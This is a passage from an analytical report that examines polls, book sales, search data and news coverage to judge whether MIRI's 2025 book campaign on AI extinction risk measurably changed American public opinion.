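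MIRI announced the book in May 2025, between the March and June readings, so the campaign could have affected the June figure. But at that stage it consisted of an announcement and some endorsements, which had probably reached few people outside the circles that already followed MIRI. The six-point rise is equivalent to about 16 million adults. It's much more plausible that something else raised the figure, or that chance in sampling accounted for part of the rise.

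The second column shows a similar pattern. The share expecting negative effects on society rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025, then stayed between 45% and 47% in later readings. Averaging the June and August figures gives a steadier baseline of 46%, the same as in spring 2026. The margin of error on that comparison is about 4.7 points.

Answers to YouGov's questions about specific harms also levelled off. The share of people very concerned about deepfakes (faked video or audio) was 63% in both June 2025 and spring 2026. Over the same period, the figure for dependence on technology went from 50% to 49%, for the loss of human creativity and drive from 49% to 50%, and for less face-to-face contact from 46% to 47%. All four had risen by about five points between March and June 2025, so whatever raised concern that spring seems to have done so before the book went on sale.

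### Questions that look alike

Several other polls mention human extinction and could easily be used for the wrong before-and-after comparison. YouGov ran two surveys in August 2025, a month before the launch, but neither reports the question about the end of the human race. The first has the same questions as the 2026 survey about AI's effects on society and on respondents' own lives, and about how often they use it. The second, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked 1,128 adults from 14 to 16 August to choose, from a list, up to three threats most likely to cause human extinction. Only 16% chose robots or AI, fewer than chose an asteroid.

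That 16% is hard to compare with the 45% from spring 2026, because the August respondents could name only three threats, and most chose nuclear war. Someone could be quite worried about AI and still leave it out, so the difference may not mean that fear of extinction nearly tripled after the launch. YouGov describes the list as a tracking question, so it may well ask it again, and the August result would then be an excellent baseline. No later result seems to be public.

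Another mistaken comparison would show a fall in concern. When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" will end the human race, 41% were concerned, four points lower than the spring 2026 figure for AI. AI is a technology, so everyone who is concerned that AI will end humanity should also be concerned that a technology will, and the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. The gap could be due to chance, or people may think of different things when the question doesn't mention AI.

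The third result that could mislead is Quinnipiac's September 2026 finding that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is 28 points above YouGov's spring figure, but YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, which is a more extreme outcome than a potential threat to survival. Quinnipiac published no earlier result for its question, so the 73% belongs with the one-off polls.

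Even the YouGov polls that used the same wording differed in whom they surveyed and where the question appeared. The 2023 polls covered US adults, while the later ones covered adult citizens. In the first 2023 poll, the question was the last of three. In spring 2026 it came at the end of a long list, after questions about deepfakes, surveillance, weapons and lost jobs, which could have put people in a gloomier mood.

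The question is also ambiguous. Some people will say they are "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, others because extinction would be terrible even if it is very unlikely. The book is meant to move people from the second group to the first, but a reader who made that move would give YouGov the same answer before and after reading it.

By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had diverged, which the national figure doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't fit well with the campaign's attempt to reach both sides, which included publicity on Steve Bannon's podcast at launch, though the campaign couldn't control who listened. Because the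 comparison starts in 2023, it doesn't show whether liberals changed their minds before or after the launch.

### Eleven months between readings

Quinnipiac's two polls on daily life were 11 months apart, with the launch near the middle. Pessimism rose from 44% to 55%, but two polls can't show when the rise happened. If pessimism grew steadily by a point a month, about five points came before the launch and six after it. If all 11 points came in May and June 2025, the book had nothing to do with them. If they came in the last week of September, the book would be a plausible cause.

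YouGov polled more often than Quinnipiac, which helps a little in dating the change. The figure for its society question was 41% in April 2025, the month of the first Quinnipiac poll, and 46% the following spring, soon after the second. The full five-point rise had happened by June 2025. On the question closest to Quinnipiac's, about effects on people's own lives, the negative share fell slightly between August 2025 and spring 2026. If both pollsters measured the same shift in opinion, most of it probably came before the launch.

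That is only an inference, because the two pollsters offered different answer choices. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between good and harm. YouGov also offered "neither positive nor negative", which 28% chose for their own lives in both surveys. A mildly uneasy person can keep choosing that middle answer, but has to pick a side in Quinnipiac's poll, so Quinnipiac may have detected a change that YouGov missed.

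The closest pair of readings around the launch is about jobs. A poll for The Economist by YouGov (2026) on 13–16 February found that 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, which was not significantly different from September 2025. Pessimism about jobs rose by 14 points over the longer interval between Quinnipiac's polls. Either most of that rise came before September, or the two series don't move together.

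But answers about jobs also provide evidence for the other side. The share of workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce jobs in their own industry rose from 31% in June 2025 to 41% in spring 2026. That ten-point rise is larger than the margin of error on the change, which is about eight points because only people with jobs answered. The share who feared for their own jobs or pay hardly moved, from 35% to 36%.

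Frequent polling also has a drawback, since more readings make it more likely that a random change will be mistaken for a real one. In June 2025, 26% of adults expected AI to have positive effects on society. The figure was 32% in August, 26% again in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) in January, and 31% in the spring. In January, a campaigner could have accurately announced that optimism had dropped six points since just before the launch. That would have been misleading, because the January figure matched the previous June's, and by April optimism had regained five of the six points.

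The longer the gap between two polls, the harder it is to attribute a change to the launch. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that doubts about the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly grew between 2023 and January 2026, based on a Fox News question. That period includes the early excitement over ChatGPT as well as the launch and its aftermath.

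### Gallup's fall and recovery

In the Bentley–Gallup survey, 40% of Americans thought in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. The figure was 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share therefore rose by about a quarter in the year of the book's launch, but this only returned it to roughly its 2023 level. Gallup reports both comparisons.

Any estimate of the campaign's effect depends on what the figure would have been without it. If it would have stayed at 31%, something raised it by eight points. If it would have kept falling at its average pace since 2023, about 4.5 points a year, it would have reached 26.5%, and the increase to explain is about 12 points. But if the 2025 reading was unusually low and the figure would have returned to the midpoint of the two earlier readings, 35.5%, only three or four points are left to explain. And if it would have returned to its 2023 level anyway, there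 is nothing to explain. We can't tell from three readings which of these is right.

YouGov's extinction series also fell and then recovered, from 46% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024 and back to 45% in 2026. Most of that recovery happened before the launch. The share of workers who expected fewer jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31%, then rose to 41%. The three series reached their lowest points at different times.

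Pew Research Center found no such dip. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and the next three readings were 51%, 50% and 52%. The large rise came in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which was also the year Yudkowsky's TIME article came out, and the share changed little in the year of the launch.

Young adults turned against AI considerably during that year, but they had been doing so at about the same rate before the book came out. According to Pew, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. It had also risen eight points the year before, from 39%, so the 2026 figure is exactly what the earlier trend would have predicted without the book. Gallup's figures for its youngest group rose similarly, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Samples of a single age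 group are small, so neither series can show whether the trend changed slightly in late 2025.

### Questions that nobody repeated

MIRI's central policy aim is a ban or pause on superintelligence, but no pollster seems to have asked Americans the same question about such a policy both before and after the launch.

Other surveys that might have filled part of the gap do not span the launch either, at least in published form:

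- Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran waves of its Pulse survey in mid-2024 and early 2025, but there is no sign of one after the launch.
- The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, whose 2023 results appeared among the early polls above, also seems to have no published wave from after September 2025.
- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) does repeat its questions, with about 1,300 adults each time, but the first wave was in February and March 2026 and the second that summer.
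- The October 2026 question from the Associated Press and NORC on the pace of AI seems to have no earlier result in the same words.

The Annenberg series will be useful for judging later campaigns, possibly including MIRI's activities in the second half of 2026, but it can't show what people thought before the book came out.

### How much the issue matters to people

Lakshya Jain polled 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. He found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

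If 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but ranked other issues higher, then only about 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction. The other 4% or so who prioritised AI were about one in 18 of the 73% who did not think extinction likely. Because the figures are rounded to whole numbers, these rates are too close to tell apart. Believing that AI will probably cause extinction seems to make voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a top issue.

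This is bad news for MIRI's theory that persuading the public will lead to government action. It also means most voters who do put AI first are probably thinking about something else, perhaps jobs or data centres.

"Don't care" is too strong, though, because voters could name only two issues. Somebody who can't pay the rent may put prices and health care first and still worry about superintelligence. Others may have said "likely" without having thought much about it before being asked. A better test would be whether the risk of extinction from AI changes anyone's vote when two candidates disagree about it, but few voters have had that choice.

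The Argument's poll has no counterpart from before September 2025, so we can't tell whether the 6% of voters who put AI in their top two priorities was a rise. If the share had been 3% before the launch, two ordinary polls of 1,000 people could easily have detected the change. The margin of error is smaller for shares near zero, and for a change from 3% to 6% it is about 1.8 points, before any allowance for weighting. Asking voters about their priorities in August 2025 would therefore have been one of the cheapest ways to look for an effect of the campaign.

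## Book sales and the size of the audience

Opinion has to move by about 5.5 points, or nearly 15 million of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States, for two typical YouGov polls to show a change. A campaign can only persuade people who come across it, so counting its readers and viewers is one way to check whether it could have moved opinion that far. Nobody has published a full count, but the bestseller lists considerably narrow the range of possible totals.

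### One week on the lists

MIRI reported in its December 2025 appeal that the book had reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. That was the combined list, which adds print and ebook sales together. The book entered the hardcover nonfiction list dated 5 October in eighth place, according to The Bestseller Observatory's archive of past lists, *Best Sellers* (2025).

The book dropped off the hardcover list after one week. It is not among the 15 titles in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) for 12 October, or on the list for 19 October. It may have returned later, perhaps before Christmas. It is unclear how long it stayed on the combined list.

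The trade magazine Publishers Weekly ranked the book lower for the same week. Publishers Weekly (2025) did not include it in the hardcover nonfiction top ten for the week ended 20 September, but a longer version of that list, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025), ranked it 13th.

Publishers Weekly bases its list on Circana BookScan, which counts print copies sold through the US bookshops, wholesalers and distributors that report to it. The New York Times gathers its own reports from retailers it does not name, and it publishes ranks without the number of copies sold. From the two ranks alone, a reader might suspect that the Times's method placed the book higher than its sales warranted.

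The Publishers Weekly and New York Times lists agree closely about that week. MIRI's book ranked 13th on the first and eighth on the second almost entirely because the lists include different books. Of the 12 titles ahead of it in Publishers Weekly, five were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the New York Times puts on a separate advice list. A sixth, Jonathan Cahn's *The Avatar*, is also missing from the New York Times list, for reasons that aren't obvious. Without those six, MIRI's book moves up to seventh. It drops to eighth because the New York Times also ranks Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* above it. That book came out in 2024 and was presumably too old for the Publishers Weekly list of recent books.

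### How many copies that took

Neither the publisher nor the authors seem to have released a sales total. But Publishers Weekly prints the number of copies sold in its weekly tables, which can be used to set limits on the book's sales even in weeks when it isn't listed.

MIRI's book can't have sold more than 9,217 copies in its launch week. It ranked four places below David McCullough's *History Matters*, which was ninth. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* table for the week ended 27 September lists 15,205 total sales for McCullough's book, 5,988 of them in that second week, which leaves 9,217 for the first.

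The book in 15th place, a steadily selling self-help title by Joseph Nguyen, provides a rough lower limit. It sold 6,006 copies the week after the launch and 5,336 the week after that. If it also sold about 6,000 in the launch week, MIRI's book sold between 6,000 and 9,200 print copies through BookScan's outlets in its first five days on sale, including preorders.

The book was outside the top 25 for the next two weeks, so it should have sold no more copies each week than the title in 25th place. In the second of those weeks, that title sold 3,735 copies, according to Publishers Weekly.

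| Week ended | New York Times hardcover nonfiction | Publishers Weekly hardcover nonfiction | Most copies the book could have sold at BookScan outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 | 8th | 13th | about 9,200 |
| 27 September | outside the top 15 | outside the top 25 | about 3,700 |
| 4 October | outside the top 15 | outside the top 25 | about 3,700 |

Together these come to about 16,600 copies in three weeks, and the true figure is probably lower.

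The last two limits depend on the tables being complete, which they may not be. Brené Brown's *Strong Ground* first appears in the table for the week ended 4 October, with 11,320 copies sold that week and 78,462 so far that year. About 67,000 copies must therefore have sold earlier, probably most of them the week before. That many would have put the book second in the previous week's table, but that table omits it. Publishers Weekly could have missed MIRI's book in the same way. But the New York Times also dropped MIRI's book in the same two weeks. The last title on the newspaper's 12 October list, Jill Lepore's *We the People*, ranked only 32nd in Publishers Weekly that week, so it sold fewer than 3,700 copies. MIRI's book probably sold even fewer.

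MIRI's book was a bestseller, but its sales were near the low end of the range for bestsellers. The term describes a book's rank among that week's titles, so the number of copies sold varies widely. Kamala Harris's *107 Days*, published a week after MIRI's book, sold 170,124 copies in its first week. The fantasy novel *Onyx Storm* sold about 1.3 million in its first week at outlets that report to BookScan, according to Publishers Weekly's *First Week Sales of Onyx Storm Top One Million* (2025).

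The only figure for first-year sales is a forecast from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. In February 2026, bettors on its page *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78% chance to worldwide sales of 20,000 to 99,999 copies, an 18% chance to 100,000 to 499,999, and almost no chance to a total below 20,000. They were estimating from outside, and one of them had suggested the range by comparing the book with earlier books about AI, without citing a source for those books' sales.

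The same page displayed an "expected" figure of 201,991 copies, but the most likely range was well below 200,000. The expected figure is an average over every option, and about a third of it comes from the three options above a million copies, which had a combined chance of only 2%.

It is unclear whether or how the market has since resolved. Its terms were vague from the start. The page showed a closing date of 14 May, although a year from publication ran until September 2026. Users also asked whether ebooks and audiobooks would count, but got no answer.

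### What the counts leave out

BookScan's figures exclude ebooks, audiobooks, translations and sales in Britain. They also don't count people who borrowed the book from a library or a friend. Audiobooks may matter more than usual here, since MIRI says the book made Audible's list of the best of the year.

A political book from 2026 gives some idea of the possible gap. Simon & Schuster announced that Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan's *Regime Change* had sold more than 300,000 units in the US in its first week. BookScan counted just under 78,000 hardcovers (Hershberger, 2026, *‘Regime Change’ Sells 300K Units in First Week*). Both figures can be right, because the publisher included all formats, preorders and orders it could not yet fill, while BookScan counted hardcovers that its outlets had sold.

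The publisher's figure was nearly four times BookScan's. At the same ratio, the three-week maximum of 16,600 for MIRI's book would become about 64,000. That is probably too high, because few publishers have a large backlog of unfilled orders to add. But the gap shows that a BookScan figure is a poor estimate of total readership. A publisher's announcement, if there had been one, would also have needed careful reading.

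MIRI has given one indirect hint about total sales. In the appeal, it repeated the authors' earlier remark that "unless the book dramatically exceeds our expectations, we won't ever see a dime", and said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it brought in. Sales had therefore presumably not exceeded expectations dramatically by December 2025. MIRI wasn't trying to make money from the book, and the remark doesn't specify those expectations.

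### Preorders from people who already agreed

Other omissions make the audience look smaller than it was. Preorders overstate how many readers the book could have persuaded, because some of the first buyers already agreed with it.

In *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted a month before publication, MIRI employee peterbarnett (2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to order the book early. Many people on that forum have worried about AI for years. The employee explained that preorders would help the book onto the bestseller lists, and that American ones would count most. The lists can penalise bulk orders of more than about 50 copies, the employee warned, but orders of around ten were thought to be fine. The employee also asked people to buy only copies that somebody would read.

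This is a normal and legitimate practice in publishing. A place on the bestseller lists makes shops more likely to stock a book, which can bring it to people who have never heard of the authors. But the first week's sales combine four months of orders from supporters with five days of sales to everyone else. If, for example, 8,000 people bought the book that week and half of them already agreed with MIRI, the rank would reflect all 8,000 buyers even though at most 4,000 could have changed their minds.

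Nobody has published the proportion of early buyers who were supporters. Many books' sales fall steeply in the second week, so the book's own fall doesn't prove that supporters made up most of its early buyers. Sales of Harris's book dropped by 76% from the first week to the second, and sales of Priscilla Presley's memoir, published the same week, dropped by 73%.

Some supporters' orders also led to new readers. One person who replied to the post had used the preorder as an excuse to raise the subject with their parents, who were more receptive than expected and ordered a copy themselves. A supporter who buys ten copies and gives nine away could win over nine people, but BookScan would count only the ten sales.

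### From readers to percentage points

To turn an audience into a change in national opinion, multiply the number of American adults reached by the share who change their minds, then divide by the number of adults in the country:

change in points = 100 × (people reached × share who change their minds) ÷ 267 million

If the book had 100,000 American readers, which is the top of the range that Manifold's bettors thought most likely for the whole world, they would make up about 0.04% of US adults, or one in 2,670. An ordinary poll of 1,000 adults would probably include none of them.

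If the book made all 100,000 readers worried about superintelligence, and none had been worried before, national concern would rise by 0.04 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the smallest change the polls can detect. If each reader also lent the book to two friends and it convinced them too, the rise would be 0.11 points.

A typical national poll would still have missed the effect if MIRI's book had persuaded every buyer and sold as well as Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory*, the most popular title in the same tables. *The Let Them Theory* had sold more than 2.2 million print copies in 2025 by late September, equivalent to 0.8% of the number of American adults.

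So the book's readers can't have moved a national poll by themselves. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the sales total, because it would hold even if the estimates here were 100 times too low.

Interviews on programmes such as *Breaking Points* and Hank Green's channel reached more people. MIRI gives no breakdown of the "millions of views" it reports for them, so every number in the next table is an assumption, including the allowances for repeat viewers and for viewers outside the United States. The share who change their minds is net of anyone the authors put off.

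| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total views | 3 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Share of views from American adults | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Views per person | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| American adults reached | 400,000 | 2.5 million | 20 million |
| Share who change their minds | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| People who change their minds | 20,000 | 250,000 | 4 million |
| Change in national opinion | under 0.01 points | 0.09 points | 1.5 points |

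The effect in the middle column is more than twice what persuading every one of 100,000 readers would produce, but it is still too small for polls to detect. Pollsters would have to interview more than two million people before the launch and another two million after it to get the margin of error on the change down to 0.09 points.

The assumptions in the generous column are unlikely. An organisation with 50 million views would probably claim "tens of millions" rather than "millions", and one in five is a high conversion rate for an interview, especially since many people who choose to watch an hour about AI and extinction are already worried. Even with these assumptions, the result is 1.5 points, well short of 5.5.

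The persuasion rate is the weakest assumption, because a good interview might persuade far more than one viewer in ten. But even if all 2.5 million people in the middle column changed their minds, national opinion would move by only 0.9 points. At a rate of one in ten, the authors would have to reach about 147 million people, more than half of American adults, to move opinion by 5.5 points.

These are national averages, and the audience was surely not spread evenly. The share who encountered the argument could have been many times higher among people who listen to long podcasts about technology or who work in Congress. A survey of such a group might detect an effect too small to see in a national survey.

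### Journalists, podcasters and politicians

Sales figures and view counts may miss much of the book's influence, because books rarely change public opinion by persuading one reader at a time. A columnist can write about the book for people who will never buy it, a podcaster can borrow an analogy from it, and a senator can repeat a line from it in a hearing. Their audiences can then pass the argument on to others. It may have reached millions of people this way who could not name either author.

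MIRI wrote in its appeal that people seem more receptive to the problem when they hear about it through channels they already trust. For 2026, it planned to produce less new material and spend more effort supporting others who were warning their own audiences. Its list of people who endorsed or promoted the book includes Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose followers presumably overlap very little. Video makers had also begun explaining parts of the book on their own channels.

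The reply shows that a large effect is possible, but it would still require a very large audience and a high persuasion rate. If one in ten people were persuaded, a 5.5-point change would take something like 1,000 presenters and columnists, each passing the argument on to 147,000 American adults whom none of the others had reached. Television and large newspapers could provide audiences of that size over a year. The persuasion rate is less plausible, because these audiences would get only a second-hand summary, and even a full interview might not persuade more than one person in ten.

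Some people who passed the argument on were not recommending it. MIRI describes journalists' reactions as often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Readers of a hostile review learn that two researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but they also get reasons not to believe it. Such reviews could increase awareness of the warning without changing how many people believe it, or could even reduce belief.

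The book could influence policy without shifting public opinion. Changing the minds of 20 members of Congress could matter more for policy than gaining 100,000 ordinary readers. That would be a success by MIRI's standards, but no opinion poll would show it.

The reply also makes the book's influence much harder to trace, because a presenter who warned about superintelligence in the spring of 2026 might not remember where the idea came from. Still, if the book reached the public mainly through other people's articles and programmes, there should have been more of them after September 2025 than before, and more people should have searched online for what they had heard.

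## Search interest, page views and news mentions

Counts of Google searches, Wikipedia page views and news articles can reveal effects too small for a poll to detect. The News International's *AI anxiety rankings* reports an estimate by the poker website VIP-Grinders that Americans search for "superintelligence" about 45,600 times a year, or 3,800 a month. The source is weak, but if the estimate is roughly right, another 3,800 searches would double a month's total.

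Nobody seems to have published Google Trends figures for the book's title, the authors' names, "superintelligence" or "AI extinction" in the weeks around the launch, or Wikipedia page views for the same period. These figures matter most, and anyone can look up the raw data for free. Nearly all the published figures come from September 2026, a year later, when a resignation at Anthropic drew much more attention than the launch had.

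### How Google Trends builds its index

Google Trends charts people's interest in a search term over time, but it doesn't show how many searches they made. Google explains that the tool takes a sample of searches and divides those for the term by all searches in the same place and period. It then rescales the results from 0 to 100. In its training material for journalists, the Google News Initiative describes the rescaling: the tool divides every point on the chart by the highest one. For a weekly chart,

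index = 100 × (term's share of all searches that week) ÷ (largest weekly share on the chart)

A score of 100 marks the busiest week on the chart, whether that week had a few hundred searches or a few million. Extending the dates or adding a second term may change the highest point, which would rescale every other score.

The figures in this table are invented. They show one book title on two charts. The second chart covers a longer period, which includes a later, larger peak.

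| Week | Searches for the title per 100 million searches | Index on a chart ending in December 2025 | Index on a chart ending in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Launch week | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| October 2025 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 30 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 400 | — | 100 |

Searches rose tenfold in launch week on both charts, but the launch is the highest point on the first and only a small bump on the second. The second chart is also less precise because its index is rounded to whole numbers. A score of 1 could stand for anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so a reader with only the scores of 1 and 10 couldn't tell a sixfold rise from a 21-fold one.

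Google also shows a term with very few searches as 0. To protect people's privacy, it adds random noise, which is most noticeable when there are few real searches. It warns that a one-off spike in a rarely searched term may not reflect real searches.

A term's search volume is easier to judge when compared with that of a familiar term. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, found that searches about AI alignment had roughly quadrupled in two years. Over ten years, though, they had risen only from the level of "digital scent technology" to about the level of "colonization of the moon".

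### Which searches would point to MIRI

The book's title is the search term most clearly tied to the campaign. Nobody had a reason to Google those six words before May 2025, so almost every search for them around the launch must have come from the campaign, directly or indirectly. A spike in launch week was practically guaranteed, because several thousand people bought the book that week and many of them had presumably looked it up first. The spike would show only that a book had come out, so it would be more useful to know how high it rose compared with searches for a familiar term, and how much of it remained by January 2026.

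The authors' names are nearly as good, although Yudkowsky already had a following and his name is hard to spell. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, spells it "Yudkowski" on its page about the book, and people who search for him probably make the same mistake.

People use the term "AI extinction" throughout the debate, not only when discussing the book. They could have searched for it after AI scientists and executives signed a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, or after the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, without hearing of the book.

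"Superintelligence" is the worst of the four because interest was already growing before the launch. By 1 September 2025, Exploding Topics' *Ai superintelligence* put "AI superintelligence" at 2,900 searches a month and rising steeply. Exploding Topics, which sells data on search trends, doesn't explain the figure. A further rise that autumn might only have continued the trend.

Companies also use the word in their names, and someone who searches for one of them may only be looking for a job there. Later that September, Exploding Topics' *Technology Trends* ranked "Safe superintelligence inc", an AI company, the top trending topic in technology. Searches for it had grown by 1,900%, but only to 880. Another start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

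In September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". American searches for the two-word term roughly tripled at one point, while interest in the rest of the world didn't change (TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*). CNN's data analyst Harry Enten found that people in all 50 states still searched more for "artificial intelligence" (The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum*). But a researcher who saw only the rise in "super intelligence" could wrongly attribute it to MIRI's campaign.

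### The record week in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning that AI developers sincerely think AI could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

That week, views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record for the page, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *America’s great AI freakout has begun*. Google searches for "Will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000% from August to September, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?*. Without knowing August's level, we can't tell whether searches rose from 20 to 1,020 or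 from 20,000 to more than a million.

If September 2026 was the Wikipedia article's busiest time ever, then the launch, the May 2023 statement and the October 2025 statement each brought it fewer readers than it had then. This sets only a loose upper limit on the launch's effect, since the launch could have tripled the article's page views or left them unchanged.

Wikipedia would be easier to use than Google Trends for filling the gap because it publishes actual view counts, though these still need cleaning. In its analysis of Wikipedia traffic, Pew Research Center (2026) excluded pages with a mobile share below 5% or above 95%, since such extreme shares suggest bots. It also excluded the article on Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had been using her as an example query.

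A fall in Wikipedia's overall traffic also complicates comparisons between 2024 and 2025. After noticing odd traffic from Brazil in May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, updated its bot detection. It then found that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, a fall it attributes to AI answers and social media (FlowingData (2025)). An article with the same number of page views in autumn 2025 as in autumn 2024 would therefore have gained about 9% relative to Wikipedia as a whole.

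There are search figures for Coxon's week but none for the launch in September 2025. Journalists mostly report search data when there is a spike, so the lack of reports suggests that any spike at the launch was small, though perhaps nobody checked.

Accounts from 2026 support this. Soares told the Wall Street Journal that "the message never broke containment until now". The Los Angeles Times wrote that Yudkowsky had been trying to publicise the danger for years "with little luck", and Mint's *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic* described many worrying developments that hadn't captured the world's attention on their own. But these accounts all date from the biggest wave of attention so far. The previous autumn was bound to look quiet next to 150 million views, just as the launch does on the second invented chart.

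Searches for the book's title are also a weaker measure of the campaign's effect after Coxon's resignation. Soares said his publisher had told him that he sold more books that Wednesday than he usually does in a week, which is at least seven times the normal daily rate. Searches for the title probably jumped as well. Coxon's resignation prompted this interest, although the book was there to find because of the campaign.

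### Is rogue superintelligence "routinely mentioned"?

MIRI made its claim about mainstream coverage in its December 2025 appeal, eleven weeks after the launch, and gave no count to support it. To test the claim, a researcher would need to collect every article on the AI industry that a fixed list of news outlets published in those eleven weeks and in the same weeks of 2024. The researcher would then check whether a larger share of the 2025 articles mention that a superintelligence might escape human control, and whether that share is large enough to call routine.

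News mentions have to be measured as a share of all AI articles, because newspapers may also have been publishing more about AI in general. In an invented example, 300 of 5,000 AI articles mentioned rogue superintelligence in autumn 2024, and 450 of 9,000 did in autumn 2025. Mentions rose by half, but the share fell from 6% to 5%.

The choice of outlets also affects the result. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gathered 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts. Forbes published 836 of them and The New York Times 366, so a count of mainstream coverage would depend heavily on which of the two was classed as mainstream. The Guardian alone published 38% of the British articles, so a few editors could change the national figure. The study appeared in July 2025, too early to cover the launch.

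*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) provides the closest thing to a baseline. It sorted news coverage from six regions by the kind of AI risk discussed. Existential threats got the most emphasis in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% of coverage of AI risks, so the North American figure was presumably no higher. The share would have been smaller among all articles on the AI industry, which include those about share prices and new products.

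Nobody seems to have published a count of American articles from autumn 2025 sorted in the same way. MIRI's claim would look sound if the result were 25%, but like wishful thinking if it were 10%.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses the yearly share of Wall Street Journal articles that concern AI risk, up to the end of 2025. This can't show whether the campaign changed news coverage, because the 2025 figure combines the 107 days after the launch with the 258 days before it. The study also covers AI risks in general, which it calls a prominent and persistent topic since 2016, and rogue superintelligence is a much narrower subject.

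Whether coverage appears to have risen or fallen also depends on the starting point. When the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked in its podcast why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse, it was comparing the present with the time when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause. Coverage in autumn 2025 could have been heavier than in August but still lighter than at that earlier peak, in which case MIRI and the podcast's producers would both be right.

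### Attention from people who disagree

Even a perfect count would measure only attention, which people also give to claims they don't believe. Two months after the launch, El Louadi (2025) discussed the book at length in *Humanity in the Age of AI* to argue that warnings of extinction mainly distract from the power of technology companies. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction story something the AI industry has imposed. Ethics Unwrapped explains the book to students. A news or citation count could treat all three as mentions of the same idea, and their readers might search for the title.

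A search index doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded from critics or from students researching an essay. Google cautions that a spike doesn't mean a topic is "popular" or "winning", only that many people are searching for it "for some unspecified reason". Searches for "what do you need to survive" also rose more than tenfold around the time of Coxon's warning, but a historian quoted by Independent en Español thought that some of the interest in survival skills might come from a longing for a simpler life.

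The Wall Street Journal reported that week on several people who heard the warning and weren't persuaded. Patrece Lucas, a mental health counsellor in Detroit, sent Coxon's CNN interview to her group chats. A few friends agreed with her, while others decided she was "the weird friend". An executive coach talked to about a dozen chief executives at an event in the Bay Area, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

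How long attention lasts is more informative than how high it peaks. Someone who has read the Wikipedia article on AI risk rarely needs to look it up again, so page views can stay high for months only if new readers keep arriving. If the article had twice as many readers in January 2026 as in August 2025, and there was little AI news that January, that would suggest interest was still spreading after the publicity had ended. A spike that faded within two weeks would suggest a burst of publicity that reached supporters and curious people and then stopped.

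A spike in interest could fade even if the campaign had persuaded people, because a reader whom the book convinced in September has little reason to google it in November. A lasting rise wouldn't prove persuasion either, since it could come from critics who keep writing about the book and new students who look it up each term.

The surge of interest in September 2026 gives a rough check on how much attention moves opinion. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views, and about two weeks later, in late September, a Quinnipiac poll found no more pessimism about AI in daily life than in March. That question wasn't about extinction, but the biggest burst of attention on record did not visibly change people's general opinion of AI. The book's launch almost certainly drew much less attention.

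## Surveys and experiments with people exposed to the argument

Sales, views and searches show how many people paid attention, but not whether the argument persuaded them. The most direct way to test this is to ask people the same questions before and after they hear the argument. Only one published survey seems to have done this with an audience for the book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of people at a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Soares gave the talk, and Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, moderated.

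### An evening at Harvard

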